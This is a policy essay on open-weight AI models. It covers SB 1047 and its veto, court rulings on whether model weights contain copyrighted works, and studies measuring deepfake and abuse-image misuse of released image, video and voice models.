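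The bill's final text did not ban publishing weights, but its rule on unreasonable risk would have treated open and closed models differently. A company that sells access to a model that can explain how to make a dangerous virus can screen requests, check who its customers are and argue that the remaining risk is reasonable. If the company publishes the weights, users can remove those protections, so that argument fails and the release could be illegal even if selling access is legal.

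The number of models affected would have depended on how dangerous they were. In July 2024 NTIA had found that no model helped more with biological weapons than the internet did, so a developer could have released a frontier model on that evidence. As models improved, the rule would have become harder to satisfy unless developers kept dangerous material out of the training data. The bill could therefore have ended open release near the frontier, but only for models that carried an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Wiener's supporters would have said the bill was meant to prevent those releases.

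The June letter also contained an argument against its own claim. Its signatories complained that computing costs fall so fast that a competitor might train a similar model six months later and escape regulation. They were right about the effect, because state officials could change the bill's calculation limit but not its $100 million limit, which would rise only with inflation. If a model cost $120 million to train and the price of computing then halved, an equally capable one would cost $60 million and fall outside the law. Over time, models at the level of "today's frontier" would thus have become exempt from the bill's duties.

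The effect of fear of lawsuits is harder to judge from the bill's text. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that opponents worried most that companies like Meta would reduce their liability by no longer releasing models, leaving nothing for startups that couldn't afford to train their own. A company that gives its weights away earns little from each release to offset the cost of a trial. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could also compare the developer's safety protocol with those for similarly powerful models, and closed developers can include more protections in theirs. Meta might well have become more cautious even if it would have won in court.

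### What the performers endorsed

In September, SAG-AFTRA, NOW and the political group Fund Her each wrote to Newsom in support of the bill, according to The Verge's *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom to sign AI safety bill* (2024). SAG-AFTRA pointed to the required tests and safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons. The union added that it knew the dangers of AI "all too well" from pornographic deepfakes of its members and the theft of their likenesses, and called SB 1047 "a measured first step". NOW, the country's largest feminist organisation with roughly 500,000 members, argued that AI disasters would disproportionately harm vulnerable groups, including women.

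More than 125 people from film, television and music followed with a joint letter on 24 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom to sign* (2024) also lists Shonda Rhimes, Ava DuVernay and Pedro Pascal among the signatories. They thanked Newsom for two laws on digital replicas that he had just signed at SAG-AFTRA's headquarters. According to SAG-AFTRA, one requires a performer's informed consent before anyone uses a replica, and the other protects performers who have died. The signatories wrote that SB 1047 "is not about protecting artists — it's about protecting everyone".

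Their description was accurate. The bill did not deal with consent, payment, training data or imitation, so it would not have helped a voice actor whose clone was for sale online. The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill* reports that SAG-AFTRA was tracking 18 other AI bills that year, mostly on replicas, deepfakes and copyright, and that it had never before backed an AI bill outside its own industry.

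Their reasons varied. Jason Winston George, an actor on the union's board, called performers "the canaries in the coal mine" after the 2023 strike, which was partly over AI. Sean Astin, another board member, wanted SB 1047 because no other bill tried to regulate the largest language models. The comedian Adam Conover dismissed talk of a robot uprising as "fluff and BS and marketing" but thought the billionaires running the industry were causing real risks. Supporters of the bill evidently didn't have to share the fear of losing control to AI that motivated many of its sponsors.

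The earlier deepfake campaign may have helped bring the performers in. SAG-AFTRA, NOW and Encode Justice had all backed it, and Encode Justice co-sponsored SB 1047 with the Center for AI Safety, which had supported Critch's letter. The Verge suspected that the union and NOW saw strategic value in joining, since other bills, including the proposed federal NO FAKES Act on digital replicas, dealt more directly with their concerns. Christian Nunes, NOW's president, described the bill as part of a wider effort to hold large technology companies accountable.

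The performers appear to have said nothing about open weights. None of the seven actors and film-makers quoted on the bill by The Verge and the Los Angeles Times mentioned the subject. They spoke of billionaires, Silicon Valley giants and the need for guardrails. SAG-AFTRA's support for SB 1047 therefore does not show that it opposes open models, though its members' complaints about deepfakes often involve such models.

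Mozilla also presented itself as an opponent of big technology companies, and for that reason opposed the bill that the performers supported. The performers were focused on the developers SB 1047 would have regulated, which were those that could spend $100 million on a single model, in practice very large or very well-funded companies. Mozilla worried about people who would have had no duties under the bill but depended on those companies to keep publishing weights.

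A smaller group, the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA), made the most direct attempt to combine creators' demands with those of safety advocates. On 19 September its president, Tim Friedlander, and a fellow of the Center for AI and Digital Policy wrote to Newsom asking him to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013, a bill on training-data transparency. NAVA (2024) argued that together the bills would make companies more open about their models and more accountable for them. AB 2013 was the more useful of the two for voice actors because it could reveal something about the recordings a company had used. This letter did not mention open models either. Newsom signed AB 2013.

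### The veto

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. In his veto message, he objected that the bill selected models by their cost and size (Newsom, 2024). He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticised the bill for applying strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, whether or not it was used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

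Newsom's veto message does not mention open models, but at a conference in San Francisco earlier that month he had worried about a "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", and said he wanted to preserve California's dominance in AI. He may have given the objections of open-source groups more weight than his written reasons suggest.

The reasons Newsom did give offered those groups little reassurance. He objected that the bill ignored small models, and its $100 million threshold did exclude the image and voice generators behind most deepfakes. The measures proposed in Critch's letter would have covered those generators. A law that met Newsom's objection would have had to cover models like Stable Diffusion, and so would have imposed duties on many more open developers than SB 1047 did.

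## 2023 to 2026: Courts consider whether a downloadable model contains copies

Copyright law could restrict open-weight models even where a bill like SB 1047 fails. It lets owners control who copies and distributes their works. If a model's weights contain copies of paintings or songs, anyone who downloads the weights copies those works, and a site that offers the download distributes them.

The same finding about a closed model would affect far fewer people. OpenAI's customers receive answers from GPT-4 but not the model file, so if the file contains song lyrics, OpenAI is the obvious company to sue. With an open-weight model, copyright owners might also sue hosting sites such as Hugging Face, companies that build products on the model, and people who keep it on a laptop. Hugging Face showed more than 6 million downloads of one version of Llama 3 in a month, according to the U.S. Copyright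 Office's May 2025 report on AI training, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*.

A ruling of this kind would depend on what a model had memorised, and not on how dangerous it was.

### How weights can hold a copy

Some AI companies and their supporters say that a model contains no copies. To support this view, Public Knowledge told the Copyright Office that Stable Diffusion's weights take up about 4 gigabytes, while the two billion images in its training dataset take up about 80,000 gigabytes. The weights therefore have room for about two bytes per image, enough to store two letters of the alphabet.

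At an average of two bytes per training image, the model can't contain every image, but it may still contain some. Training can devote much more of the weights to a picture that appears in the data many times. The 109 near-exact copies reported in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* came from tests of the most duplicated images.

A language model stores text less directly, as weights that give each possible next word a probability. The U.S. Copyright Office describes a test of Llama 3 with the linguist Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". After "Colorless", the model gave "green" a 20% probability, and it gave each later word more than 90%. After "green", the chance of getting the last three words right is at least 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. Reproducing a long passage reliably requires much higher probabilities. If each word of a 100-word lyric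 had a 90% chance, the model would produce the whole lyric about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per word, it would succeed more than a third of the time.

The Office reasoned that if a model can produce a near copy of a work that the user did not supply, the work "must exist in some form in the model's weights". Under US law, a copy exists if a work is fixed in some medium and people can perceive or reproduce it with the help of a machine. A JPEG file also stores a photograph as numbers that describe waves, and it still counts as a copy. The Office saw "a strong argument" that copying weights also copies the works they have memorised, even if the person copying them took no part in the training.

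The argument helps only copyright owners whose works the model has memorised. If the model can imitate an illustrator's style but can't reproduce any of the illustrator's pictures, the illustrator has no claim of this kind against people who download the model.

### *Andersen v. Stability AI*

In August 2024 a federal court in California allowed Karla Ortiz, Sarah Andersen and other artists to pursue their claims about Stable Diffusion itself. At this stage the court had to assume that the artists' factual allegations were true, so it decided only that their claims were plausible.

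The artists argued that offering Stable Diffusion to the public meant distributing their works. Loeb & Loeb's *Andersen v. Stability* (2024) quotes the court's view that this depends on whether the works are "contained, in some manner, in Stable Diffusion as distributed and operated". The artists had alleged that they were, and their claim could stand even if the model held the works in mathematical form.

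They also accused Stability AI of inducing infringement, or encouraging others to infringe, for example by distributing a product for that purpose. According to Sookman (2024), a copyright lawyer, the court found it plausible that Stability had designed the model to help users infringe. Stability said any copying was a glitch, and the court left that question for later. The court allowed a similar claim against Runway to proceed.

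Stability objected that the artists were presenting the same claim twice. IPWatchdog's *California Court Issues Mixed Order in Pivotal AI Copyright Case* (2024) reports that the court wanted evidence about how the model works and how people outside Stability use it before resolving the objection. The difference between the two claims matters to open developers because a claim of direct distribution fails if the weights contain no copies, but an inducement claim might survive because it concerns what users make and what the developer intended.

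The case could also affect people who download models, because the court refused to dismiss claims against a company that had used the trained model without helping to train it. The U.S. Copyright Office cited this decision when it warned that later copying of a model's weights could infringe copyright.

The artists still have to prove their allegations. In February 2026 the court postponed the case again at Andersen's request. The delay put it last on the list of expected fair use rulings in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sarah Andersen's copyright lawsuit, the 1st filed v. AI companies* (2026). Getty Images, which licenses photographs, is also suing Stability in California. In April 2026 a judge let most of Getty's claims proceed, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Getty Images Stability AI Ruling 2026* (2026).

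### *Kadrey v. Meta*

A group of authors sued Meta, claiming that its Llama models were themselves infringing adaptations of their books. In November 2023 the court rejected that claim as "nonsensical". The authors had not alleged that Llama could output copies of the books or anything similar enough to infringe. The *Andersen* court distinguished the case because the artists had made different allegations about how Stable Diffusion worked, and the U.S. Copyright Office agreed with the distinction.

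The better-known ruling, on 25 June 2025, concerned Meta's copying to train Llama. Meta had tried to license books from publishers but gave up because it was "more difficult than anticipated", according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* It downloaded books from pirate libraries instead. Judge Vince Chhabria found that the training was fair use.

The judge did not give all AI training the same protection. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now, but Court Leaves Door Open* (2025) describes his interest in market dilution, the idea that AI output might flood the market and reduce sales of the books used in training. The authors suing Meta hadn't offered enough evidence of this, but others might.

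The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) points out that the ruling contains no analysis of whether weights are copies. The court considered memorisation only as a possible cause of lost sales, and saw little proof that Llama reproduced the books. Meta had also trained its models further to stop them from outputting memorised text.

Meta's victory doesn't establish that people may freely copy Llama's weights. Fair use depends on what each person does with a work, so Meta's defence might not protect a company that had downloaded the model. If another author proved that a Llama model had memorised a novel, that company would need its own defence.

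In June 2026, 13 authors asked for permission to appeal early, and Meta opposed the request, according to Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026). The rest of the case concerns the distribution of books rather than of Llama. The authors say Meta uploaded pirated copies to other people while downloading its own. AI Law Wiki's *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc* lists the hearing for 25 February 2027.

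### *Getty Images v. Stability AI* in London

Getty also sued Stability AI in Britain, alleging that the company had copied millions of its photographs. Tobitt (2025) reported in Press Gazette that Getty dropped its training claim during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. The main remaining copyright question was whether Stability was liable when people in Britain downloaded Stable Diffusion from sites abroad.

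British law can hold people liable for importing infringing copies or dealing in them commercially, if they know or have reason to believe that the copies infringe. The rule was written with objects such as pirated DVDs in mind. On 4 November 2025 Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that it could also cover something intangible, such as a downloaded file. But she held that the file had to contain a copy, and found that Stable Diffusion's weights did not contain one.

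Getty's central argument was that the model became an infringing copy as soon as Stability made it. The judge called this "entirely misconceived". Stability had copied photographs during training, but this didn't make the finished weights a copy. She described the weights as "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt" (quoted in Sookman, 2025, *Copyright infringement and AI*). If she had accepted Getty's argument, the rule could have covered every model whose training involved infringing copies, including models that had memorised nothing.

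The judge also said that no version of Stable Diffusion's weights had ever stored an infringing copy. That goes further than the research supports, since the tests in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* recovered near-exact copies from version 1.4. A photographer who could show that the model had memorised a particular picture would have a stronger argument than Getty's central one.

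By late December 2025 the judge had given Getty permission to appeal. She said the legal question had "potentially far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and software in general. If Getty wins, British companies that build on foreign open-weight models may need to know how the developers obtained their training data, even if the models can't reproduce any of it.

### *GEMA v. OpenAI* in Munich

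A week after the London ruling, the Munich Regional Court decided that a closed model did contain copies. GEMA, which represents composers, lyricists and music publishers in Germany, had sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced substantial parts of song lyrics. According to Taylor Wessing, users did not need to trick it into doing so. The court found that the lyrics were "reproducibly fixed" in the models and that this counted as reproduction, regardless of how memorisation works.

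Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* reports that the evidence included the probabilities the models gave to successive pieces of the lyrics, and that these probabilities were "often close to 100%". Probabilities that high let a model recite a long passage, as the 100-word example shows.

OpenAI relied on an exception in EU law for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, explains that the court accepted this defence for preparing the training data but not for training the model. The exception did not protect lyrics that stayed in the weights, because they no longer served any analysis.

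The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics and stop storing them on infrastructure in Germany, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The court recognised that a developer can't easily remove something from a trained model, but still made OpenAI responsible for preventing further infringement. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* suggests that OpenAI could block the lyrics with filters, buy licences or retrain later versions.

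Filters and retraining would help an open-weight developer much less, because neither changes the copies people have already downloaded. By the Munich court's reasoning, someone in Hamburg who had downloaded such a model would also have a reproduction of the lyrics. The ruling binds only OpenAI, but its reasoning would cause more trouble for open models than for closed ones.

Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the court mistook incidental memorisation for copying and undermined the purpose of the data-mining exception. OpenAI has appealed to Munich's Higher Regional Court, and the EU's Court of Justice may have to settle the question.

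### Why London and Munich disagreed

The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* presents the two rulings as a direct contradiction. The judges described weights differently, but they were also deciding different claims on different evidence.

GEMA showed that the models output particular lyrics. Getty's main argument concerned how Stability had made Stable Diffusion, so it didn't depend on getting the model to output any photograph. A judge could find, without contradiction, that GPT-4 contains a song and that Stable Diffusion doesn't contain Getty's photographs.

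The two courts also applied different legal tests. The London judge had to interpret "infringing copy" in a British law about importing and dealing in goods. The Munich court applied the right to control reproduction, which EU law defines broadly, so a lyric stored as probabilities could count as a copy.

The courts still disagree about what it means to store a work. The London judge stressed that weights hold learned patterns, while the Munich court asked whether the work could be recovered from them. Legal scholars A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, whom the U.S. Copyright Office quotes, offer a way to reconcile these views. They argue that a learned pattern can be very general, such as how light falls on water, or so specific that it amounts to the training example itself. The Munich approach fits this account better because it examines each work separately, but it leaves anyone who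 downloads a model unsure how many memorised works the model contains.

### Can an open release rely on safeguards?

Under US law, copying may still be lawful if it is fair use. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. The U.S. Copyright Office argued that safeguards against reproducing copyrighted text can help a developer on the first and third factors. A model with such safeguards is less of a substitute for the books it was trained on, and copying whole books is easier to justify if little of their text reaches the public.

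The Office's main example was Google Books. Google scanned millions of complete books but showed at most three short snippets for each search term and permanently hid one page in ten. An appeals court accepted this as fair use. The same court ruled against TVEyes, a service that let customers watch any number of ten-minute clips of television broadcasts.

Google kept the scans on its own servers. If it had published them alongside an optional snippet viewer, anyone could have avoided the viewer's limits by opening the scans directly. A downloadable model that has memorised books poses a similar problem, since most of the safeguards the Office describes work outside the weights.

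| Safeguard | In a closed service | In a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking certain prompts | The developer applies it to every request | The user can leave it out |
| Checking output for copied works | The developer applies it to every answer | The user can leave it out |
| Hidden instructions not to imitate artists or characters | The developer adds them to each conversation | The user can delete them |
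| Training the model to refuse | Works until someone gets around it | Works until someone gets around it or fine-tunes it away |
| Removing duplicates before training | Reduces memorisation | Reduces memorisation equally |

The Office gave weight only to safeguards that work, and acknowledged that users can bypass or weaken them. An open developer would probably get little credit for filters that users can switch off. It has a better argument if it prevented memorisation during training. The Office said that copying whole works may be reasonable when little of the material becomes accessible, "whether due to training techniques or choices made in deployment", but a downloaded model retains only the effects of the training techniques.

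*Kadrey* is somewhat encouraging for open developers because Meta won a fair use ruling for Llama, a model whose weights it gives away. But the court had seen little evidence that Llama reproduced the authors' books, so the ruling doesn't show that removable safeguards would protect a model that does reproduce books.

Publishing weights for free can also help a developer's case. The Office said a company's research might count as non-commercial if any profit from the release is remote. That argument is weaker for a company that uses the model in paid products or demands licences from its largest users. Meta's Llama 4 licence, for example, requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to get further permission. The Office also wanted courts to look at financial ties between those who train a model and those who profit from it. Doing so would address the "data laundering" that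 Jiang's group described.

The report advises Congress and the public but does not bind courts. The day after its publication, the Trump administration removed the head of the Copyright Office, Shira Perlmutter. An appeals court later stopped the administration from interfering with her work while the dispute continued.

### Licences and the control of output

An agreement between music publishers and Anthropic shows why rightsholders may prefer to deal with companies that keep their models closed. Universal Music and other publishers had sued Anthropic, saying its model Claude reproduced lyrics on request. In January 2025 Anthropic agreed to keep its safeguards against infringing output and apply them to new models. The publishers could object if the safeguards failed. A court order, cited by the U.S. Copyright Office, made the agreement binding. The agreement was not a licence and did not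 end the lawsuit, but it gave the publishers continuing control over what the service produces.

Anthropic can keep such a promise because requests to Claude pass through a service it controls. Meta could make the same promise for its own chatbot, but not for copies of Llama on other people's computers. Payment for each generated song would be just as hard to enforce.

A single payment before training would suit open developers better. But the music company would then be selling permission for anyone to generate competing songs indefinitely, so it would probably ask for a high price or refuse. Developers can release open weights trained on licensed data, as Bria did with FIBO, though Bria bans commercial use without a further agreement.

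The Copyright Office recommended letting the licensing market develop without government intervention. It found licensing workable for some kinds of work and some models, but was unsure whether it could supply everything developers need, according to Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases "Pre-Publication Version" of Report on Copyright Issues*. If the terms are left to bargaining, companies with money and control over their output have an advantage.

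EFF argues that broad licensing requirements would leave AI in the hands of a few large companies, shut out small developers and weaken fair use for researchers and artists. It accepts that creators have legitimate concerns about AI but doesn't think that expanding copyright would save their jobs from automation. It supported fair use in several lawsuits, including *Kadrey*, where it defended Meta on competition grounds.

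On 1 September 2026 the US Justice Department made a similar argument in a statement supporting OpenAI in its litigation with the *New York Times* and other publishers and authors. The department said that requiring licences could favour the richest technology companies, according to Shimel's *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security?* (2026). Shimel, a publisher who wants AI companies to pay, replies that News Corp and the *Financial Times* can already negotiate with OpenAI, while small publishers have little leverage. The government's statement doesn't bind the judge. The final written arguments on the two sides' requests for a ruling without trial are due by 6 November 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026).

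The cost of copyright liability gives EFF's argument some support. Anthropic agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 titles, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026. A nonprofit like EleutherAI could not pay anything close to that. But Anthropic was settling claims about books from pirate libraries, and the court had ruled that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use. A small developer can avoid that liability by not using pirated books.

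EFF's argument is also mainly about permission to train. Even if courts accepted it, they might still hold developers responsible when a model reproduces a work it has memorised. A company that keeps its weights private could respond to complaints by adding filters, but a developer that releases its weights would have to prevent memorisation beforehand. If it failed, the sites and companies that passed the weights on might be liable too.

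## 2023 to 2026: What studies of released image, video and voice models found

Most of the evidence on abuse concerns what people do with a model once they have it, but one of the earliest findings was about training data. In December 2023, Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B, the list of image links used to train Stable Diffusion, included links to child sexual abuse images.

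Thiel's team at the Stanford Internet Observatory compared hashes (digital fingerprints) of images in the LAION-5B training dataset with those of known abuse images. The observatory's announcement, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, reported hundreds of known images. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023) put the total at more than 1,000. The researchers had checked only part of the dataset, so the true number is probably higher.

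Even 1,000 images would be only about one in six million of the dataset's links. But each one harms a real child again, and Thiel told 404 Media that anyone who had downloaded the full dataset almost certainly held illegal material. The finding is less useful for explaining why image generators can produce such pictures. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Harm without limits* (2026) explains that a model that has learned about children and about sex separately can combine the two, so removing the illegal images would not remove the ability if adult pornography stayed in the training data.

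Thiel also wanted action on the models, and told Fortune (2023) that legitimate sites could stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion, especially those without safeguards that people often used for abuse. LAION published a cleaned dataset in August 2024, but developers had already trained widely used models on the old one.

### The Internet Watch Foundation's figures

The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity that finds child sexual abuse material online and gets it removed. In 2025 its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse. Of these, 3,443 were videos, compared with 13 the year before.

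The rise in videos is alarming, but the overall total grew more slowly. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* reports 15,036 items across 2024 and 2025, which implies about 7,000 in 2024. On those figures, the annual total grew by about 15%, while still images fell by about a third. The foundation cautions that its counts depend partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. It thinks the open video models released in 2025 may have contributed to the rise in videos.

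The foundation calls open-source systems "the tool of choice" for offenders. These systems run offline, accept any prompt and leave no record with a company. The foundation's analysts have seen offenders on dark web forums warn one another against cloud services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because the companies that run them might trace users. Some forums ban members who try to use such services. One forum the analysts examined in December 2025 offered 202 customised models, including some that copied the likenesses of known victims.

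This is the most direct evidence that some offenders choose open models because they are open. But it comes from analysts' observations, and the headline figures do not separate material made with open models from material made with closed ones. The forums may also give a skewed picture, since their members care unusually strongly about anonymity, and other offenders, such as a teenager who uses a phone app to make a fake of a classmate, may never visit them.

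### Adapters that copy real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a University of Oxford study, gives the most detailed count for adults. The researchers collected the records of every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai and found 34,439, which people had downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. Four in five were LoRA adapters. The people depicted were not all film stars, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

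The researchers then examined 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, an open-weight image generator released in August 2024, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They judged from the names and descriptions that 2,083 were meant to depict a real person, and 96% of those depicted women. Models of real people made up 7% of the Stable Diffusion variants and 29% of the Flux variants. By December 2024, 44% of Flux adapters on Civitai copied real people.

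Uploads of celebrity models jumped in the month that Flux was released. This timing is consistent with the researchers' view that a better and more easily customised base model made deepfakes easier to create, but does not prove it by itself.

The study measures the supply of models better than any harm from their use. For ethical reasons the researchers generated no images, so they know what uploaders advertised but not what downloaders made. Some downloaders may have wanted only harmless portraits, but a person can make any number of images with one downloaded model, and the researchers could not observe models exchanged in private. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the celebrity models "sexy" and only 0.2% "nude", but they had reason to be discreet because Civitai prohibited sexual depictions of real people.

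A few people uploaded many of the celebrity models. One user had uploaded 975, while half of the 2,804 uploaders had posted just one. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that banning the most active uploaders could therefore slow the supply.

### The rules of model-sharing sites

Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represented. This rule covered nearly every adapter in the study, but Hawkins and colleagues still found almost 200 on the site, which seemed to act mainly on complaints. Civitai had nearly ten times as many and a weaker rule. It banned suggestive pictures of real people, but in practice the ban applied to the sample pictures on a model's page and not to what the model could produce. An uploader could show a modest portrait and hint at the adapter's real purpose in the description.

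Civitai did better at keeping out child abuse material. The Oxford team found no models on the site for making realistic pictures of minors, and Civitai said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models for making abuse images.

In May 2025 Civitai banned all models of real people, under pressure from new regulations and payment companies. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that users saved more than 5,000 of the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. The ban may still have helped, because 5,000 is a small part of the 34,439 that the Oxford team had counted. But the re-uploads show the limits of one site's rules, and why the deepfake letter of February 2024 called for distributors to be liable as well as developers.

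Rules also depend on the people who make the models. For *Policy or Community?* (2026), Kang, Lin and Hwang interviewed 19 people in the United States who customise and share image models, most of them as a hobby. All 19 accepted that models for child abuse images or realistic pictures of identifiable people could cause further harm after release. Twelve wanted sites to take decisive action against models capable of serious harm.

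Seven makers objected to strict rules. They could not be sure that the base models they had built on were safe, or control what users did afterwards. One found that people had used his model to make pornography, which he had not wanted. Another, who made memes about football players, thought that a ban on models of real people would also block harmless jokes.

Several developers wanted to see who used their models and to block people who misused them, but like Stability AI, they had given up that control by letting people download the models.

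The makers were less concerned about the artists whose work they used. They often scraped pictures without confirming the licence, and some thought this was roughly fair use because their models combined many sources. One said he couldn't find affordable licensed images that suited his idea. Yet nine worried that other makers would copy their models and take their audience. Their private online communities punished members who took one another's work without credit. But they strictly enforced rules against harmful models only when the harm affected a member, so such norms give illustrators outside the group little protection.

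The 19 volunteers can't represent everyone who shares models, and people who make abusive ones had little reason to take part. But the interviews suggest that many ordinary hobbyists would accept a ban on the worst models if the rules were clear.

### Video models and the effect of filtering

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (December 2025) is the fullest attempt to connect developers' choices with later misuse. Its authors do not oppose open models. Stephen Casper studies how to manage their risks, and Stella Biderman of EleutherAI had signed Mozilla's statement defending them.

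The researchers chose ten families of open video models, each with more than 10,000 downloads a month. They counted search results for each family on Reddit, Civitai and an archive of Civitai models, then compared each family's share of the sexual results with its share of the ordinary ones. Alibaba's Wan 2.x had 16% of the ordinary Reddit results and 40% of the sexual ones. Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion had 24% and 46%. These measures are rough because the sexual results include fictional characters and consenting adults, and the researchers assume that a model popular for such material is also popular for abuse.

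The ten developers had published very little about safeguards. None reported testing what a model could do after someone fine-tuned it on sexual material, although much of the misuse happens this way. Alibaba's technical report had one sentence about filtering sexual content. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all ten developers and received one brief reply.

Their best evidence that safeguards matter comes from three generations of Stable Diffusion. Stability AI filtered adult images out of the training data for version 2, then appears to have resumed training on them for the next generation, SDXL.

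| Version | Adult images in training data | Sexual models on Civitai | Sexual models per 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | Largely unfiltered | 37,075 | 49 |
| 2.x | Filtered out | 186 | 20 |
| SDXL | Not disclosed | 19,015 | 69 |

The number of sexual models fell by more than 99% from version 1 to version 2, but filtering did not directly cause all of that drop. The ratios imply that people built about 76,000 other models on version 1 and only about 930 on version 2, so they mostly ignored version 2 for non-sexual uses too. The ratio of sexual models to others was about 60% lower for version 2. Users also complained that version 2 was poor at depicting celebrities and imitating artists' styles. Some said that people had abandoned it because it couldn't make sexual content. If so, filtering also explains part of the general decline.

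Stability AI released a safer open model and lost users, who could keep using the old one. A company that filters its data carefully may lose its audience to one that does not.

Kamachee and colleagues reject the argument that safeguards are pointless once unsafe models are circulating. They compare deepfakes with online piracy, where anyone determined enough can find a free copy. One study they cite concluded that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill, so an extra obstacle might stop them too. The researchers therefore argue that developers and sharing sites can substantially reduce the harm without a ban on powerful open-weight models.

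The argument is weaker for committed offenders. The Internet Watch Foundation describes people who spend months mastering complex methods for making abuse images, and these people would probably tolerate an extra step. Filtering and moderation seem most useful against impulsive misuse, which may be the larger problem in schools.

### How far open weights are to blame

OpenAI released DALL-E 2 and Stability AI released Stable Diffusion four months apart in 2022. DALL-E 2 was closed, and OpenAI filtered its training data, blocked celebrities' names and could suspend accounts. Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people. Models derived from Stable Diffusion became standard tools for making such images.

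This comparison supports the case against open weights, but the two models also differed in their training data and safeguards. Stable Diffusion 2 had open weights and was used much less for sexual content, so access to the weights can't fully explain the difference.

In late December 2025, users of Grok, a closed product from xAI, used its image-editing feature to make sexual images of real people from photographs without their consent. It was one of the largest known waves of abuse, and at its peak Grok produced 7,751 sexualised images in an hour. Users did not need to download a model or train an adapter. A closed company that chooses weak safeguards can make abuse easier than an open model does, because it also supplies the computing power and a simple interface, but it can change the product for everyone at once.

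Many abusive products are not clearly open or closed. Nudify apps, which turn ordinary photographs into sexual ones, often run on remote servers, and their customers never see the model weights. But according to Kamachee and colleagues, customised versions of open models power many of these apps. Counting such an app as closed would understate the role of open weights, although the authorities can still shut it down.

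The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than campaigners often make. People can make sexual deepfakes without open weights, but they need open weights to run a customised model offline, where no company can monitor them, and to share that model freely. How much open weights add to the total number of deepfakes is unknown, because none of these studies estimates how many images people would have made with other tools, and a marginal-risk calculation requires that estimate.

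### Voices

Some of the best-known cases of voice cloning involve closed services. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received automated calls that imitated President Biden's voice, and the man who made the recording said he had used the commercial service ElevenLabs. In 2025, Consumer Reports examined six commercial voice-cloning products and found that four let its researchers clone a voice from a public recording without any technical check that the speaker had agreed.

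One of those four companies was Lovo. Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, had sued it in 2024, alleging that it had cloned their voices without permission and sold the results. They objected to how the company used their recordings, which keeping the model closed did not prevent. SAG-AFTRA also did not distinguish between open and closed tools in its letter supporting SB 1047.

Open voice models, like other open models, are hard to withdraw once released. Microsoft published a speech model called VibeVoice in August 2025 and disabled its code repository the next month, after finding that people had used the model in ways the company had not intended. By then others had copied it. Microsoft did not describe the misuse, so the episode does not show how much harm the model did.

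These cases show that people can clone voices with both open-weight and closed tools, but they can't show which kind leads to more fraud or takes more work from actors. Closed services can require checks before allowing a clone, such as asking the speaker to read a new sentence aloud, but this is an advantage only if they do it.

### Characters, celebrities and logos

*Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, July 2026) directly compared three open-weight image generators with eleven proprietary ones. The researchers work at Sony, which owns characters and music that AI models can imitate. They used 1,809 prompts about 201 celebrities, fictional characters and company logos. Some prompts named the subject, such as Wonder Woman, while others only described her costume and appearance.

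The open models refused nothing. All the proprietary services refused something, but the differences between them were large.

| Models | Share of prompts refused |
|---|---|
| Three open-weight models | 0% |
| Stability AI's paid services | About 1% |
| Google's models | 5% to 11% |
| OpenAI's models | 11% to 16% |
| Runway's Gen-4 Image | 31% |
| Amazon's models | 37% to about 50% |

Stability AI's paid services were hardly stricter than the model it lets people download. All fourteen models produced recognisable characters, people or logos for more than 10% of the prompts, and most did so for between 30% and 45%. A company that keeps its model closed can block requests, but few of these companies blocked many.

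The refusal rates are more reliable than the figures for recognisable output, because the services reported refusals themselves, while another AI model judged the pictures. In an earlier check, that model's judgements matched human labels only 68% of the time.
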